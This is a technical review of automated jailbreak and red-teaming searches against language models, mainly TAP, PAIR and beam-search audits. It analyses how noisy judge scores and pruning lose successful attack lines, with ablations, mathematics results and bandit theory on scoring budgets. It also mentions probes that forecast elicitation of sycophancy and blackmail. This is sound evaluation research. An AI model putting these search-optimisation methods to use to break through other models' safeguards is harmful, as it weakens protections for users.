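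Nodes that survive a cut tend to have scores that overstate their quality, because pruning favors nodes whose scoring errors happen to be high. If all 40 candidates in a round of TAP were equally good, the ten survivors' scores would still be too high by an average of about 1.2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scoring error. Their children are scored with new errors, so they would tend to score lower than their parents even if they were just as good.

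In the model with one good candidate, the best of the 39 ordinary candidates averages about 2.15σ above their mean. The good candidate averages only 1σ above that mean, so it has the highest score 15% of the time. It survives a cut to ten 62% of the time because it only has to beat the tenth-best of the others.

Dalal and colleagues approximate the expected lead of the best ordinary candidate as σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), where n is the number of candidates, and compare it with the gap, Δ. They conclude that search stops helping when n exceeds 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²). With a gap of 1σ, this limit is about 2.65, so search would stop helping with as few as three candidates.

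This limit is too strict, as the paper acknowledges, because a beam keeps several candidates and more than one may be good. Even a search that keeps only the top-scoring candidate does better than the formula suggests. A 15% chance of choosing the one good candidate out of 40 is six times the chance from a random choice. Independent errors of equal size cannot make the top-scoring candidate a worse choice than a random one. If the drops with perplexity were real, they more likely came from bias, such as a preference for fluent but wrong reasoning.

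### The theorem about overrated dead ends

In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse how these errors can make a whole search fail. In their setting, a language model writes solutions to mathematics problems step by step, and a process reward model scores the unfinished solutions. An unfinished solution is viable if some continuation reaches the right answer, and a dead end otherwise. The search fails at a step if it had viable candidates but kept only dead ends.

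The analysis assumes that each score is the true value plus a bounded bias and normal noise. The noise is independent between candidates and has the same standard deviation σ for all candidates at a given step. The analysis also assumes that neither σ nor the bound on the bias grows as the solution gets longer, because an unfinished solution is easier to judge when it is nearly complete.

Suppose there are V viable candidates and D dead ends, and let Γ be the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any dead end once the bias is included. For a search that keeps only the top score, the theorem states that, for any number λ,

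P(failure) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)^V × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^D]

To prove this, Joo and Klabjan place a threshold λ above the highest noise-free score of any viable candidate. The first factor is a lower bound on the chance that every viable candidate stays below the threshold, and the bracketed term is a lower bound on the chance that at least one dead end gets above it. If both happen, the search keeps a dead end. The inequality holds for every λ, so one can choose the value that gives the strongest bound. More dead ends make failure more likely because each is another chance for a large error in a dead end's favour.

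For a beam of width w, the bracket becomes the probability that at least w dead ends score above the threshold. A single overrated dead end can push the last viable candidate out of a beam of width 1, while a beam of width 10 loses it only if ten dead ends are overrated in the same round.

With one viable candidate, 39 dead ends and Γ = σ, the theorem guarantees a failure probability of at least 65% for a width of 1 and at least 25% for a width of 10. The exact probabilities are 85% and 38%. Because the true risk can be well above the bound, the theorem can show that failure is fairly likely but not that a search is safe.

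Joo and Klabjan hold the total number of candidates fixed, so a wider beam leaves fewer children for each node, as in the table's option of width 20 with two children per node. They also extend the single-path result to cover steps where the model writes no viable continuation. If each child is viable with an independent probability p, a node with four children has no viable child with probability (1 − p)^4. At p = 0.25, that is 32%, and in those cases better ranking could not save the line. The chances of surviving each step multiply, so small risks add up over a long solution.

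They also added random errors to the scores in a test on 100 mathematics problems. Ordinary beam search solved 71 without added noise, and the reported losses imply that it solved about 62 at a moderately high noise level and 59 at the highest. These differences are rough, because the paper also gives 76 for what looks like the same search without added noise. The search still solved most of the problems at the highest noise level, probably because many had several viable lines, so it could lose one and still reach a solution.

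### What carries over to jailbreak search

The general mechanism should carry over from the model to jailbreak searches. A cut that ranks many weak candidates by noisy scores will favour those whose errors raise their scores, and a good line is less likely to be dropped when more of those errors have to occur together. The model's probabilities are less likely to carry over, because jailbreak searches differ from it in several ways.

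Few nodes in a jailbreak search are strictly dead ends. The attacker model can drop a failing approach and write something quite different in the next round, so even a poor node has some chance of leading to a working attack. Some lines are more promising than others, but deleting the best one may only delay the search. However, a target may have no weakness that the attacker model can exploit, whereas a mathematics problem has a right answer to find. The theorem assumes that the set contains a viable candidate, so it doesn't give the probability that there was one.

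Judge scores do not follow a normal distribution either. When every candidate gets the same score each time, as can happen among refusals, the good one has a 25% chance of surviving no matter how many times the judge scores it. A later jailbreak attempt is also not necessarily closer to success, so there is no obvious basis for Joo and Klabjan's assumption that noise falls in later rounds.

Good lines may also produce more than one good child. With two good candidates among the 40, a gap of 1σ and independent errors, at least one survives 85% of the time. If every good node left at least two good children, a line would survive three cuts more than 60% of the time, compared with 24% if each left only one. A target with many related weaknesses is therefore much harder to miss than one with a single narrow weakness. The single-child calculation applies to the narrow case.

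The 85% figure depends on the two children having independent errors, which siblings often do not have. If their errors were identical, pruning would keep or remove both, and the second child would add almost nothing.

Shared errors also help the rivals. If the judge makes the same error on all four children of a parent, three overrated families are enough to fill all ten places. If the errors were independent, ten candidates would have to be overrated separately.

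Joo and Klabjan address this kind of error by assuming that similar candidates have similar errors. They choose a set of candidates with high scores, minus a penalty for similarity within the set. A viable candidate can then replace the weakest member of an overrated cluster if it scores only slightly lower and differs enough from the others. This doesn't conflict with Mahamunulu's result, because it uses information besides the scores. On 500 mathematics problems, with a small Phi model and the larger of their two budgets, the method raised accuracy from 66.4% to 70.2% compared with keeping the top scores. It was best or tied for best in 14 of their 16 comparisons. A jailbreak search could likewise keep candidates from different families, though the gain would depend on how similar the judge's errors are within a family.

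Averaging can make a good candidate less likely to survive if the judge is biased against it. Suppose the candidate is 1σ better than the others but the judge underrates it by 1.5σ, so that on average it scores 0.5σ below them. It survives a cut from 40 to 10 only 12% of the time with one scoring, and 5% with the average of four. Keeping ten at random would save it 25% of the time. Averaging lowers its chances because it reduces the random errors that sometimes lift the candidate into the top ten.

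This could happen if the judge gives higher scores to a certain style of response. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier research which found that judges gave more weight to features such as politeness and formatting than to correctness or safety. Such a judge might rank a polite, well-organised refusal above a terse reply in which the target had begun to comply. Before running many scorings, an evaluator would need to check how the judge scores partial successes like these.

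Even error-free scores would not always prevent a good line of attack from being pruned. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs an example in which a language model writes an answer step by step and the search knows the exact value of every unfinished answer. That value reflects both how good the possible continuations are and how likely the model is to write them. Beam search can still fail unless its width grows exponentially with the number of steps. Precise scores protect a line only if they measure what it could become with further development, and TAP's judge scores only the response the node has already received.

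## What experiments show about width, pruning and ranking

How often pruning discards a good line depends on the gap and the noise, and evaluators rarely know either. Researchers can work without knowing them by changing one part of a search and counting how many attacks it still finds. Several studies have done this with attacks on language models, but none isolates the attacks lost to pruning. The most direct evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers have continued the discarded lines and checked whether any reached the right answer.

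### TAP's ablation

Mehrotra and colleagues ran two ablations of TAP, each removing one part of the system to see how much worse it did. They used GPT-4 Turbo as the target and the same 50 requests.

| Version | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without the topic check | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching (b = 1) | 48% | 33.1 |

The version of TAP without the topic check, which the paper calls "TAP-No-Prune", still keeps only the ten highest-scoring nodes each round. Full TAP has the same limit, so comparing the two cannot show how many attacks the search misses because of the limit.

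The topic check clearly saves queries, but its effect on the success rate is less certain. Full TAP succeeded on 42 of 50 requests, and the version without the check succeeded on 36 of the same 50. If the check made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 23% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of results as independent. A paired test would use only the requests on which the two versions disagreed, which the paper doesn't list. Its result would fall below the usual 5% threshold only if the version without the check never succeeded where full TAP failed.

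Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that the rate was lower because off-topic candidates may fill all ten places in a round, leaving no room for on-topic ones. If so, the width limit was causing pruning misses, and the topic check prevented some of them by removing off-topic candidates before the limit applied. They don't report how often this happened.

The drop from 42 successes to 24 without branching is much too large to be chance, but the topic check may explain part of it. A search with one child per node sends few queries, so the experiment evened out the budgets by running it 40 times on each request and counting a success if any run succeeded. Each run is a single chain, which ends if the topic check deletes one prompt. Since the average over all requests was 33.1 queries, the failed requests averaged at most about 63, or 1.6 per run out of a possible ten. Most chains therefore seem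 to have ended almost immediately. When a node has four children, the topic check can delete two or three and the search can still continue from the rest. Branching may have helped TAP mainly by providing these spare children, rather than by giving the judge more candidates to rank.

### Changing the score that ranks the nodes

In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) kept the shape of TAP's tree but replaced the score that decides which nodes survive. Their score takes into account what the target might have written as well as what it did write. The method uses the target's probabilities for each next token (a word or part of a word) to build a small tree of likely openings to the response, eight tokens long with at most two options at each step. A judge labels each opening as harmful or safe, and the score is the total probability of the harmful ones. A candidate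 that the target refused can therefore still rank highly if the target came close to complying.

They ran TAP with each score 120 times on each of four open-weight targets, all with seven or eight billion parameters. The table shows how often each version's tree contained a successful attack. (The Llama percentages fit 102 runs rather than the stated 120.)

| Target | Both succeed | Only with judge score | Only with probability score | Neither |
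|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.3% | 19.6% | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 55.8% | 8.3% | 17.5% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.0% | 13.3% | 18.3% | 48.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.2% | 11.7% | 8.3% | 25.8% |

On every target, each version succeeded in some runs where the other failed. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the two scores expose different weaknesses, and they recommend using both.

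But pruning can explain very little of this disagreement. The tree has a branching factor of 2, a width of 3 and a depth of 3, so it generates 2, 4 and then 6 candidates and discards only one before the final round. Most of the disagreement is probably random variation between runs. Two runs with the same judge score might disagree about as often, but the main results don't include that comparison. On Qwen, the two versions succeeded 33% and 38% of the time. If their successes had been independent, at least one would have succeeded in 59% of cases, but the actual figure was 52%. The combined rate was also lower than independence would imply on the other three targets. Running both versions found more attacks than running one, but a second run of either might have done the same.

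A search can also miss an attack by finding it and then returning a different node, and the experiment gives clearer evidence of this. When the probability score also chose which node to return, the success rate fell from 73.3% to 31.7% on the DeepSeek target and by 21 to 34 percentage points on the others. The trees contained working attacks that the search did not report. Standard TAP avoids this because it stops and returns the first node that scores 10. A search that ranks its nodes by some other signal needs a judge to check all of them at the end.

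### Random survivors

Jao and Lampinen tested how much ranking matters by choosing the survivors at random. They searched for 18 kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy and blackmail, in conversations of up to 12 turns. This covers more than jailbreaking, but the search has the same structure. Each search used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the attacker model, kept four of eight candidates each turn, and collected 96 replies in all. The targets were Google's 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models, and they ran each version of the search ten times for every behaviour and target.

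The baseline was Petri, an open-source auditing tool that leaves these decisions to the attacker model. Petri follows one conversation at a time, and the attacker model decides when to back up and try something else. Petri needs one reply per turn and the beam search needs eight, so Jao and Lampinen ran Petri until it had used as many tokens as the matching beam search.

They compared four ways of choosing the survivors. One was random. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and forecast how strongly the target would show the behaviour in the coming turns. The other two used a *value probe*, a simple linear formula that makes a similar forecast from the target's internal activations. To train it, they took conversation trees that a judge had already scored and worked backwards from the ends, giving each node s the value

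V(s) = r(s) + 0.9 × (the average or the maximum of V over the children of s)

where r(s) is the judge's score for that node. The "expected" probe learned to predict the version with the average, and the "max" probe the version with the maximum. A node can therefore have a high value before the behaviour appears, if its descendants went on to show it.

After each search, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every node from 0 to 1. The table gives the highest score in each search, averaged over the 18 behaviours.

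| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri, same number of tokens | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random survivors | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, expected probe | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, max probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Searching several branches and keeping a random subset beat Petri by 0.24 on the smallest target and 0.15 on the other two, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.1. Ranking the branches with either probe, instead of keeping them at random, added another 0.06 to 0.10. Ranking them with Claude Opus 4.8 added about 0.1 on the two smaller targets, but only 0.04 ± 0.07 on the largest, which is indistinguishable from zero. So about two-thirds of the probes' advantage over Petri came from searching several branches at once, and a third came from choosing which ones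 to keep.

These results don't show that pruning is harmless. Jao and Lampinen kept four of eight branches in every beam search, so the experiment cannot show what a wider beam would have found. Under random selection, a line with one good child per turn has a 3% chance of surviving five cuts. The random searches scored well anyway, which suggests that many branches could elicit most of these behaviours. The difference between random and ranked selection would probably be much larger for a target with a single narrow weakness.

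The methods differ greatly in how much compute they use. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored each candidate three times, which took 3 × 8 × 12 = 288 extra calls to a large model per search, three times the number of replies from the target. The probe adds almost no compute, because the target already computes the activations while writing its reply. The probe's average result was within 0.05 of the judge's on every target. An evaluator needs access to the activations, which rules out models available only through an API, and example conversations to train the probe on. Those conversations can come from a weaker model. Probes trained on conversations with Gemma 3 4B scored 0.79 on the newer Gemma 4 31B, compared with 0.68 when survivors were chosen at random.

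The probes' training target does not quite match what a red team wants. Because V adds up scores over time, a branch that would score 0.3 on each of five turns is worth about 1.2, while one that would score 0 four times and then 1 is worth only 0.66. The probe would rank the second branch lower even though it has the more serious failure. This applies to both versions of V, since even the max version adds up scores along the best path.

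The outcome is also a judge model's score rather than a human verdict. The probes learned to predict judge scores, and the ranking judge and the scoring judge are both Claude models, so some of the gain from ranking could come from shared biases. The comparison with Petri could be skewed because searches that use the same number of tokens can have different numbers of nodes, and the winner's curse inflates the highest score more in a search with more nodes. This could favour either side, but the effect would have to be large to account for a difference of 0.15.

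### Counting pruning misses in mathematics

Researchers must continue the nodes that a search discarded to count pruning misses directly. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) did this in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* for two seven-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath. They used school-level word problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. At each step, a scoring model, or verifier, estimated the chance that each of 64 unfinished solutions would reach the right answer, and the search kept the top eight.

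The researchers then had the generating model complete every candidate 4 times for GSM8K and 16 times for MATH. They called a candidate valid if at least one completion reached the right answer. They attributed a failed search to generation if some step had produced no valid candidate, and to selection if a step had produced valid candidates but the search kept none of them. Selection caused between 77% and 89% of the failures, depending on the model and the problems.

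The classification is imperfect. If the model can finish a candidate correctly only 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that all 16 completions will fail and the candidate will wrongly count as a dead end. Some pruning misses would then be counted as generation failures. A completion can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which would make a bad candidate look valid. The result is so lopsided that neither problem seems likely to overturn it.

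Most selection failures happened at steps where few candidates were valid. As the number of candidates at the first step increased to 256, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but the verifier's success at keeping one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell.

Yu and colleagues also tried picking the survivors at random, with better odds for candidates the verifier scored higher. At the most random setting, the scores had little effect. If they lie between 0 and 1, as estimated probabilities should, a candidate with the highest possible score was only about 10% more likely to be picked than one with the lowest. Yet compared with keeping the top eight, this setting raised the share of steps at which at least one valid candidate survived by 1.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH, and 11.2 on each of two sets of problems at a difficulty level missing from the verifier's training.

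Shared errors could explain this, because the top eight candidates may all contain the same mistake, one that the verifier scores highly. If 16 of the 64 candidates are valid, eight random picks will include at least one valid candidate 91% of the time. If only four are valid, that falls to 42%, so a good verifier can improve much more on random selection.

Jao and Lampinen found that ranking beat random selection, but they measured the result of the whole search, whereas Yu and colleagues checked one step at a time. A step counts as a success if it keeps one valid candidate out of eight, even if a better ranking would have kept five. A search that chose almost at random at every step might therefore still solve fewer problems overall. The lottery result is best read as evidence that this verifier's top choices were too similar. A search could correct this by reserving a few places for lower-ranked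 candidates.

### Repeated sampling overtakes pruned search

Yu and colleagues also compared the search with *repeated sampling*, in which the model writes complete solutions independently, without pruning. They gave both methods the same number of finished solutions and counted a problem as solved if any solution was right. With one solution each, the search was ahead, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points, but repeated sampling overtook it as the number of solutions grew. At 32 solutions, the search that used the verifier described above was about 10 points behind on GSM8K and 20 behind on MATH. With DeepSeekMath, the search trailed by 3 points on the easiest MATH problems and 24 on the hardest.

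The search also used more compute than repeated sampling. It generated eight candidate steps for every line it kept, so it wrote several times as much text per finished solution. At equal compute, its early lead would have been smaller and repeated sampling would have overtaken it sooner.

PAIR is the closest method to repeated sampling in jailbreak testing. TAP beat it on most targets, but this doesn't contradict the mathematics result, because PAIR runs only short chains on a small budget. Yu and colleagues found that pruned search fell behind at larger budgets and on harder problems, which correspond to long tests of resistant targets. Nobody seems to have compared TAP with a large number of independent chains under those conditions, so its better results at small budgets are weak evidence that it would also find more attacks at large ones.

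The mathematics experiments support the claim that pruning can become the main cause of failure when good candidates are rare and the ranking is poor. But the figure of 77% to 89% should not carry over to jailbreak searches, because there may be no attack to find and the attacker model can recover from a bad approach. Both differences suggest that pruning causes a smaller share of failures there, but they don't show how much smaller.

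### Ranking unfinished work

A judge can recognise success well and still be poor at telling which failures are worth developing. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this on open-ended questions in medicine and science. Like jailbreak responses, the answers can't be checked against a simple key, so a larger language model graded them using a list of criteria for each question.

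When one of two judges chose the best of several complete answers, its choice beat a single unsearched answer in all 32 settings. The average gain grew from 7.8 points with 4 answers to 17.2 points with 40. Beam search, in which the same judges scored unfinished answers from 0 to 100 for their potential, was less reliable. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Science | Medicine |
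|---|---|---|
| One answer, no search | 55.1 | 52.2 |
| Keep 1 of 4, GPT-OSS-20B as judge | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| Keep 5 of 20, GPT-OSS-20B as judge | 51.0 | 60.4 |
| Keep 1 of 4, Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge | 45.7 | 53.0 |
| Keep 5 of 20, Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge | 54.8 | 66.0 |

Every beam search did worse than no search on the science questions, but the larger searches were clearly worthwhile on the medical questions. A smaller model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, gained from beam search in both subjects. More compute always helped, but the search kept a quarter of its candidates at every budget, so width and the number of candidates rose together and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

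TAP's judge reads complete responses, but it scores them while the attack is still being developed. Most audits of jailbreak judges test them on finished attacks, so they don't show how well a judge ranks the nodes that a search has to choose between.

### Wider beams

Few studies of attacks vary the width, and those that do also vary something else. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) uses beam search to alter texts so that a classifier mislabels them. On a sample of 30 texts, a width of 10 succeeded on 28 (93%) and a width of 20 on all 30, while the average number of queries per text rose from 531 to 1,334. The narrower search therefore missed two attacks, and because a wrong label is easy to verify, this result doesn't depend on a judge's accuracy. However, the difference is small, and it may come from the branching factor,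 which rose with the width. Increasing the width to 50 took 5,308 queries per text and could not improve on the 100% success rate.

*Dive into Ambiguity* (2026) tests a search for adversarial prompts with three, six and nine branches. At the largest budget, the success rates were 17.8%, 22.5% and 19.1%. Nine branches did worse than six at every budget, possibly because of random variation, although the paper describes the results as improvement followed by a plateau. In *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, success generally rose with the branching factor and the number of turns, but the tree supplies conversations for training the attacker model. A larger tree gives the attacker more to learn from, which is a different benefit from testing a target more thoroughly.

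Widening other kinds of search has had mixed results. *Domain-Specialized Tree of Thought through Plug-and-Play Predictors* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a width of 3 was substantially better than a single path on reasoning problems, with diminishing returns beyond that. In *Automated Proving of Shannon-Type Entropy Inequalities via Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a search for mathematical proofs solved 16 of 30 hard problems with a width of 32 but only 10 with a width of 64. The paper attributes the drop to distracting branches that lead the search away from valid proofs.

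That explanation is plausible, but a difference of 16 against 10 would arise by chance about 20% of the time. The width of 32 was also the best of many settings tried, so its measured lead is probably larger than its true lead. Oddly, the wider search built smaller trees, averaging 1,525 in size compared with 2,589, and its failed runs ended on their own before reaching any limit.

The quality of the ranking seems to matter more as the number of candidates grows, which fits the theory of selection error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) keeps the width at 4 and gives each surviving node 4, 8 or 12 children. With the larger of two scoring models, the paper's method for training the scorer helped most when nodes had more children. At 12 children, the scorer trained this way beat one trained only on final answers by 4.9% on both sets of mathematics problems.

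An evaluator can look for signs of poor ranking without knowing which lines were good. In an experiment on biology questions, Dalal and colleagues recorded the scores at 2,770 selections that used perplexity. In 44% of them, the scores of the two best candidates differed by less than 0.1. At one selection, the path to the right answer was rejected because its score was 0.009 worse. They suggest checking these margins in a small pilot run and testing whether a width of 2 does better than a width of 1 before running a wider search.

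For a beam that keeps ten nodes, the useful margin is the score gap between the tenth- and eleventh-ranked nodes. On TAP's ten-point scale, ties will often make this margin zero. A large margin is reassuring only if the judge's errors are small, because a biased judge can score two nodes far apart and still rank them in the wrong order.

### The missing experiment

No published jailbreak study appears to vary only the beam width, or to continue the nodes that a search discarded. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Maple and colleagues that reports results across an attack's settings, which may include the width. Otherwise, evaluators have to rely on calculations from models and on results from other fields.

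Yu and colleagues' method would adapt fairly easily to TAP. A full TAP search discards up to 216 nodes before the final round, and giving each of them even four more queries would take 864 queries per request, more than twice as many as the search itself. Continuing only a random sample of them would take far fewer queries and could still be used to estimate how many could have led to a working attack. People would have to check the successes for false positives.

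The experiment would also need a control group, because extra queries are likely to find some extra attacks wherever the search uses them. The control would use the same number of queries to restart the search from the original request. If continuing from the discarded nodes produced more successes than restarting, that would show that pruning was the problem. If it produced fewer, evaluators would do better to restart a failed search than to widen its beam.

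## How many scorings a safe elimination needs

Until someone runs that experiment, evaluators can at least use bandit theory to calculate how many scorings a cut needs before it becomes unlikely to remove the best node. Each of the n nodes in a round is an arm with a fixed true mean score, and each pull is one independent, unbiased scoring of a new response from the target. The theory usually puts scores between 0 and 1, so a gap of 0.1 is 0.9 points on TAP's scale of 1 to 10.

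These assumptions are generous, because averaging cannot correct a biased judge and a node's score may change a lot as its line develops. The theory therefore gives the number of scorings a cut needs under favourable conditions.

### Fixed budget and fixed confidence

Researchers study two versions of the problem. With a *fixed budget*, the evaluator has T scorings and tries to minimize the chance of a wrong choice. With *fixed confidence*, the evaluator picks an acceptable chance of error, δ, and keeps scoring until the chance of error is at most δ. TAP has a fixed budget, since it scores each node once and then prunes, however close the scores are.

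Fixed confidence is more demanding in one respect, because the method has to certify its answer as well as find it, as Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*. Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, call such guarantees "verifiable" and point out that many applications have too few samples for them to mean much. Someone who only wants to find attacks can often do without a guarantee, because people can check a successful attack directly. But an evaluator who wants to claim that pruning probably lost nothing needs a guarantee about the discarded nodes.

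### Why small gaps are expensive

Averaging s scorings divides the noise by √s, so the number of scorings needed to tell two nodes apart grows as 1/gap², where the gap is the difference between their scores. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many scorings.

The earlier model, in which 40 nodes are cut to ten and one good node competes with equal rivals, shows how quickly the scorings add up. The table gives the number of times each node must be scored for the good one to survive 95% of the time. As before, σ is the standard deviation of the normally distributed noise.

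| Gap | Scorings per node | Scorings for all 40 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 2 | 80 |
| 1σ | 6 | 240 |
| 0.5σ | 23 | 920 |
| 0.25σ | about 90 | about 3,600 |

A single scoring, as in TAP, is not enough even for a gap of 2σ. Such a table is hard to use because the gap is unknown before the search and will differ from one round to the next. Bandit methods deal with this by scoring in stages and dropping the weakest arms as they go, which leaves more of the budget for close comparisons.

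### Successive Rejects

Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, proposed a method called Successive Rejects, which removes one arm at a time. It has n − 1 phases. In phase k, the method scores every remaining arm until each has a total of

s_k = (T − n) / (L × (n + 1 − k)), rounded up

scorings, and then removes the arm with the lowest average. Here L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 3.78 for 40 arms. The last arm left is the answer.

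With 40 nodes and 400 scorings, the method removes nine nodes after three scorings each and gives the two finalists 48 each. Dividing the scorings equally would give every node ten.

How well this works depends on how many arms are close to the best. If Δ_i is the gap of the arm with the i-th highest true mean, Audibert and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by

H2 = the largest value of i / Δ_i², for i from 2 to n

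and prove that

P(error) ≤ n(n − 1)/2 × exp(−(T − n) / (L × H2))

The proof compares the best arm with the worst ones still present. Before the elimination in phase k, the method has removed only k − 1 arms, so at least one of the k worst remains. The method can eliminate the best arm only if its average is no higher than that arm's. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far averages are likely to fall from true means, the chance of this happening with an arm whose gap is Δ is at most exp(−s_k × Δ²). Summing over the possible arms in every phase gives 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2 terms, and the phase lengths keep each term no larger than the exponential in the bound.

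### Sequential Halving

*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduced a faster schedule called Sequential Halving. For n arms, it divides the budget equally among log₂(n) rounds, rounded up. In each round, it scores the surviving arms equally often and removes the half with the lowest averages. With 40 nodes as the arms, there are six rounds. The first round needs at least 40 scorings to score every node once, and all rounds get the same budget, so the method needs at least 6 × 40 = 240 scorings.

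| Round | Nodes | Scorings per node | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| 5 | 3 | 13 | 39 |
| 6 | 2 | 20 | 40 |

With a beam of width 10, halving could stop after round two, having used 80 scorings. In the model with a gap of 1σ, the good node then has about a 76% chance of surviving, the same as if all 40 nodes were scored twice. Halving has no advantage there because the rivals are all equally good, so the first round has no much weaker nodes to remove.

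Halving also suits language models because their hardware can process many requests at once. In *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation*, Koyamada, Nishimori and Ishii (2024) prove that a batched version makes exactly the same choices as the original. With 40 nodes, this requires at least 24 batches and enough scorings in total.

Parupudi and Ghatak (2025), in *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration*, set out the known error bounds side by side. For Sequential Halving, the bound is

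P(error) ≤ 3 log₂(n) × exp(−T / (8 × H2 × log₂(n)))

If every arm is scored equally often, the bound is (n − 1) × exp(−T / (2 × H3)), where H3 is n divided by the square of the smallest gap. The next table shows how many scorings it takes for each bound to fall to 5% with 40 nodes, in two cases. In the first, all 39 rivals are 0.1 behind the best node. In the second, one rival is 0.1 behind and the other 38 are 0.5 behind.

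| Method | All rivals 0.1 behind | One rival 0.1 behind, the rest 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scoring | 53,000 | 53,000 |
| Successive Rejects | 146,000 | 7,300 |
| Sequential Halving | 982,000 | 49,000 |

H2 is 4,000 in the first case and 200 in the second. Successive Rejects does much better in the second case because it can drop the weak nodes early, whereas the bound for equal scoring depends only on the closest rival.

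The figures are guaranteed to be enough, but the number of scorings actually needed can be much lower. In the first case, a direct calculation for equal scoring gives about 16,000, assuming normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest that scores between 0 and 1 can have. The factor of 8 makes the bound for Sequential Halving especially loose, so the table is a poor guide to which method to use. All of these numbers are still far above the 40 scorings that TAP uses in a round, partly because the methods look for the single best node, whereas a beam only has to keep that node among ten.

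### What no schedule can avoid

A cleverer schedule could reduce the number of scorings somewhat, but Carpentier and Locatelli (2016) showed in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* that there is a limit. Let H be the sum of 1/Δ² over all the arms except the best. Whatever method the evaluator uses, there is at least one problem on which

P(error) ≥ (1/6) × exp(−400 × T / (log(n) × H))

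Researchers had widely expected that some method would achieve an error of about exp(−T/H) on every problem. The extra log(n) makes this impossible. It arises because an evaluator with a fixed budget doesn't know in advance how hard the problem is, and has to decide how to divide the budget before finding out which arms are close. With fixed confidence, the evaluator can keep scoring when the arms turn out to be close.

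The bound applies to very large budgets. Its conditions require a class of problems in which H can reach 11n², or 17,600 for 40 nodes, and a budget of more than seven million scorings. It doesn't apply directly to a jailbreak search, but it means that Successive Rejects is already about as good as a method can be on the hardest problems, apart from a constant factor. Other problems leave more room for improvement. *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (Wang, Tzeng and Proutiere, 2023) describes a method called Continuous Rejects, which can remove an arm in any round once its average is far enough behind, and proves a better guarantee for it than for Successive Rejects.

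Carpentier and Locatelli's result left open how much worse a fixed budget could be when the arms have structure, such as scores that depend on known features. Balagopalan and colleagues proved in 2026 that it is never worse by more than logarithmic factors. Their proof turns any suitable fixed-confidence method into a fixed-budget one. It divides the budget into equal stages and runs the method from scratch in each, starting with a very strict δ and relaxing it each time. With four stages, the values of δ could be 1/256, 1/16, 1/4 and 1/2. The procedure abandons any run that does not finish within its stage and returns the answer from the first run that does.

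An evaluator could use this procedure to run a confidence rule on a fixed budget, but the scorings from each abandoned run are wasted. Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the procedure less practical for small problems. In their experiment with 32 arms, it made fewer errors than Sequential Halving at every budget except the smallest, 1,000 pulls (about 31 per arm). Few jailbreak searches would use even that many scorings for one cut.

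### Budgets too small to cover every node

Sequential Halving cannot start on 40 nodes with TAP's budget of 40 scorings. It could run on ten nodes, which need four rounds and therefore 4 × 10 = 40 scorings, but the search would first have to discard the other 30 at random.

Keeping a random ten of 40 nodes can still work if several nodes are good. The sample includes a particular node only 25% of the time, but it includes at least one of five good nodes 78% of the time. The search can then compare those ten more carefully than it could compare all 40.

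Hwang and Park (2026) designed *Box Thirding* for budgets of this size. It compares arms in groups of three. The best of the three gets more pulls and moves up a level, the worst is eliminated, and the middle one waits for another comparison without using more budget. A third of the arms move up at once, a ninth after one wait, and so on, so half of them eventually move up. Waiting gives a borderline arm a second chance, which TAP never gives.

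They also divide the errors into two kinds. Either the budget runs out before the best arms become serious candidates, or the method considers them and chooses wrongly. If g of the n arms are nearly as good as the best, the chance of the first error falls roughly as exp(−c × T × g/n), and that of the second as exp(−c × T × ε²/n), where c is an unspecified constant and ε is the shortfall the evaluator will tolerate. The sum of the two depends mainly on the one that falls more slowly. The paper's main theorem uses the one that falls faster, which does not follow from the paper's argument. In a jailbreak search, having many good nodes makes it easier to include one among the candidates, but the search still needs enough scorings to recognise it.

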